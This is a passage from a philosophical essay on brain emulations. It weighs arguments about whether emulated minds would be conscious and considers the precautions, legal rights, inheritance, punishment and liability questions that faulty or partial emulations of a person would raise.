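Some philosophers think that even perfect chips might not preserve consciousness. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, supposes that seeing the basketball game simply is a particular pattern of activity across the whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it counts as brain activity. Mogensen compares this to gradually replacing the metal in a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold. At some point it is indeterminate whether the statue is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it is never a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, at some point it is indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience or none at all, but he never sees a dull pink. He is therefore never both definitely conscious and wrong about what he feels.

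This reply works only if each part of an experience is conscious because it belongs to the whole. Otherwise, replacing only Joe's visual neurons could leave him blind but still able to hear the crowd and still insisting that he could see. Mogensen points out that Chalmers himself accepts a form of this holism. Borderline consciousness is harder to accept. In the middle of Parfit's Combined Spectrum, somebody is definitely having an experience, even if it is indeterminate who. In Joe's case, there may be no fact about whether anyone is having an experience, so there would be no fact about whether he needed a painkiller. Mogensen answers that consciousness evolved gradually, so a sharp boundary between conscious and unconscious life would be implausible.

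Mogensen reports a simpler objection from Ned Block. Chalmers says Joe's mind is working properly because his functional organization is intact. But Joe's introspection is failing completely, and part of the dispute is whether an intact functional organization is enough for a healthy mind.

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, questions whether the perfect chips could exist. Besides firing, neurons change their own connections, respond to nitric oxide diffusing through the tissue, and use some molecules for both energy and signalling. Glia help regulate their synapses. A replacement that did all this might have to be very like a neuron. Cao's argument is compatible with Chalmers's principle, because it concerns which systems could share a brain's organization, not what they would experience if they did. But if Cao is right, silicon emulations may all be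 imperfect by Chalmers's standard.

Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more brain-like or more life-like. An emulation would be far more brain-like than a chatbot, but no more alive. If the relevant feature of life is some process that regulates the brain, a more detailed emulation might reproduce it, but if consciousness requires actual metabolism, no improvement to the software will make the emulation conscious.

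### Does the hardware matter?

According to integrated information theory, the same emulation could be conscious on one machine and unconscious on another. The theory identifies consciousness with integrated information, written $\Phi$, which measures how far the causal structure of a physical system goes beyond that of its separate parts. Roughly, researchers calculate $\Phi$ by looking for the division that would change the system's causal structure least. If some division makes no difference, $\Phi$ is zero and the system as a whole isn't conscious.

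In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Koch argue that a computer doesn't acquire a brain's consciousness by simulating it, just as a computer that simulates a giant star doesn't bend space-time around itself. They suspect that a conventional computer, whatever program it ran, would break up into many small systems, each with a low $\Phi$, because each element in its circuits connects to only a few others. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues apply the theory to small systems of on-off units and to a simple computer that simulates them. They conclude that the two can function identically without having the same experience.

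The theory allows for consciousness in silicon. *What we are is more than what we do* (Albantakis and Tononi, 2021) says that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are. On this theory, even a perfect emulation of Ada would probably be unconscious on an ordinary computer, while a flawed one might be conscious on chips connected like neurons. Talking to an emulation wouldn't reveal whether it was conscious, because the same program would give the same answers on both machines.

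Chalmers extends his argument to a case much like an ordinary computer. Tiny workers replace the neurons and follow the same rules. They then take over each other's tasks until a single worker does everything, keeping a written record of each neuron's state. Chalmers thinks the system would still have the original experiences, though the worker wouldn't share them. Integrated information theorists have to say that consciousness is lost at some point in this process, even though the system's reports never change. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (Shanahan, 2015) also uses neuron replacement to criticise the theory.

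The theory's defenders can reply that consciousness depends on what a system is, not what it does. This reply is consistent, but it makes the theory hard to test, because researchers usually learn what people experience by asking them.

### Precautions and their price

Laboratories may have to decide how to treat emulations before anyone settles these disputes. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Sandberg proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones, on the cautious assumption that an emulated mouse could have the same mental life as the original. A researcher who would anaesthetise a mouse before surgery should therefore give an emulated mouse a simulated anaesthetic. This default is sensible, but it can underestimate the risk from faulty emulations, because an error might cause pain that the original mouse never felt.

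Birch proposes a framework that can be applied without deciding whether an emulation is sentient. A system is a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to help identify risks and design precautions. Systems that fall short, but might qualify after more research, are "investigation priorities". Birch counts adult insects as candidates and nematode worms as investigation priorities. An emulation of an insect's brain is a candidate if it shows the same pattern of behaviour that made the insect a candidate.

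Birch trusts behavioural evidence of sentience more in neuron-by-neuron emulations of animals than in language models, because language models have learned from human writing what people find convincing. This assumes that the emulated brain produces the behaviour. Ready-made controllers help Eon's fly walk, so its walking is little evidence of sentience. If engineers repaired Ada's speech by training a model on her letters, her emulation's complaints of pain would also become less reliable evidence.

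Behavioural tests can also miss sentience. Birch counts sophisticated learning among the signs of sentience in animals, but an emulated fly with B's fault would fail every test of learning. Molaison's case is a reason not to conclude from this that the fly felt nothing.

Birch wants precautions to be proportionate to the risks, and wants citizens' panels to debate what that requires. Companies whose work might create sentience candidates would need a licence and have to follow a code of good practice. Because the technology could change quickly, Birch thinks regulation should stay ahead of the risks that current systems pose.

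Such precautions have drawbacks. Ethical review of every trial run could delay research that might help patients, and money or care could go to an unconscious emulation instead of people who certainly need it. More is at stake as the number of emulations grows. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider digital minds whose claims to resources would be far stronger than any human's, partly because companies could mass-produce them.

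Suppose a company runs a million similar emulations, and each has a 1% chance of being conscious. The expected number of conscious emulations is 10,000. But since they all use the same design, probably either all of them are conscious or none are, so there is roughly a 99% chance that protecting them helps nobody. This is a good reason not to give them a million votes, but a much weaker reason to refuse them a simulated painkiller that costs almost nothing, because if they are conscious, it would spare a million of them pain.

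### Ada's house, promises and crimes

Whether an emulation is conscious doesn't settle what it inherits from Ada. Property is the simplest case, because Ada can give it away. If the law allowed emulations to own things, she could leave her house to one in her will, and it could accept the house without being Ada. Without such a gift, its claim to the house would depend on whether Ada had survived as the emulation.

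Partial survival makes inheritance awkward. A court could give 60% of Ada's savings to an emulation that was 60% Ada, but ten such emulations would together claim six times what she owned. It would be better to divide a fixed estate among them, or to set a threshold for inheriting and admit that the threshold is a legal convention.

Someone else can keep some promises but not others. If Ada borrowed $10,000, her estate can repay it, and the lender needn't care who A is. But suppose she promised her dying mother that she herself would look after her brother. If A is Ada, the promise binds A even if A has forgotten it, as it would a human. If C is someone new, C never made the promise. Parfit thought that weaker psychological connections could weaken a commitment, so an emulation between A and C might be less bound by it. But the brother still needs just as much help, and he could reasonably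 object to losing some of it because of a scanner's mistakes.

Parfit made a similar suggestion about punishment. He imagined a ninety-year-old winner of the Nobel Peace Prize who confesses that, at twenty, he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl. Parfit thought the old man might no longer deserve punishment, because he had so little psychological connection to his younger self. If that is right, an emulation that is 60% Ada might deserve a lighter sentence for Ada's crimes.

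If there is only a 60% *chance* that the emulation is Ada, a criminal court should acquit it rather than impose 60% of the sentence, because conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The date of the scan also affects whether an emulation deserves punishment for the original person's crime. Suppose a laboratory scans Ada on Monday, and she commits fraud on Tuesday and dies on Wednesday. An emulation built from the scan may have the same greed that led her to do it, but it continues the Ada of Monday, who hadn't committed the crime. Punishing it would be unjust, though a court could still recover the money. The date makes no difference if an emulation commits a fraud of its own because its values were altered, but the laboratory might then share the blame, since it caused the alteration.

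Family ties depend on more than identity. Even if B is certainly Ada, her husband may be unable to stay married to someone who won't remember today, and no theory of identity could oblige him to love B. A court deciding who should bring up Ada's daughter would ask what was best for the child. It might find that B, though her mother, was unfit to care for her alone, and allow C, a stranger, to help.

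### Faulty emulations and the duty not to make them

Gizmodo reports Sandberg's worry that the first emulated minds might be faulty and aware of their deficits. An emulation that remembered being quick-witted could notice many times a day that it no longer was. Linssen and Koene warn that low-fidelity emulations might be prone to mental disorders, including some not found in nature. People who couldn't afford a better emulation would have to live with these problems.

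Some suffering might go unnoticed. Birch describes Kate Bainbridge, who became unresponsive at 26 because of inflammation of the brain and spinal cord. For about five months, the people treating her presumed she was unconscious. Once she could communicate again, she reported that suctioning her airway had hurt and that she had tried to hold her breath to escape it. Nobody had explained her feeding tube to her, so she wondered why she didn't eat.

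A trial emulation with broken speech circuits could be in the same position. If it ran 100 times faster than a brain and engineers left it on over a 48-hour weekend, it would experience 200 days. Developers might go through hundreds of versions before one worked.

Saving a failed version is safer than deleting it, because the laboratory might be able to repair it later. Sandberg told Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that emulations destroyed and restored from a backup can have "partial deaths", since they lose only the memories formed after the backup. B would lose almost nothing this way, because it can't form lasting memories. Deleting B and every copy of its file would be much worse, because B could never have further experiences.

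It is less clear whether a faulty emulation is worse off for having been made. If it is Ada, the laboratory may have harmed her by not waiting for a better scanner. But if it is someone new, waiting might have meant that it never existed. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Courts in most US states reject similar "wrongful life" claims, in which disabled children sue over having been born. Compensation might therefore do little to protect new individuals, so there is a case for forbidding laboratories to run emulations that are likely to suffer badly.

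Linssen and Koene suggest legal rules on minimum fidelity, comparable to human rights laws, along with protection from viruses and requirements for backups. They want clear liability when an upload introduces defects, or when an operator damages someone by running them at too low a fidelity for a long time. They also propose that an emulated person should own the hardware that runs them, much as we own our bodies.

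Liability matters because an emulation depends heavily on its operator. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, adapts a definition under which someone is extremely vulnerable if they need something to flourish, only one other party can provide it, and that party is free to refuse. An emulation would be in this position if a single company controlled its computer. Chomanski prefers competing institutions to a monopoly because emulations would be less vulnerable if more than one provider could meet their needs. But competition helps only if the emulation can move. Linssen and Koene note that a model designed for one company's hardware might not run on another's, and a faulty emulation such as B might forget that it wanted to leave.

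A minimum level of fidelity would also be hard to set. A law requiring that emulations be able to learn would protect future people from B's condition, but it might also deny a dying woman the only emulation available to her. A better rule could let her accept known defects for herself while still forbidding trials likely to cause severe distress, since the emulation might be a different person who never consented.

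High fidelity doesn't guarantee a good life either. If Ada had chronic pain, an accurate emulation would have it too. It should be able to ask its operator to remove the pain, even though that would make it less like her.
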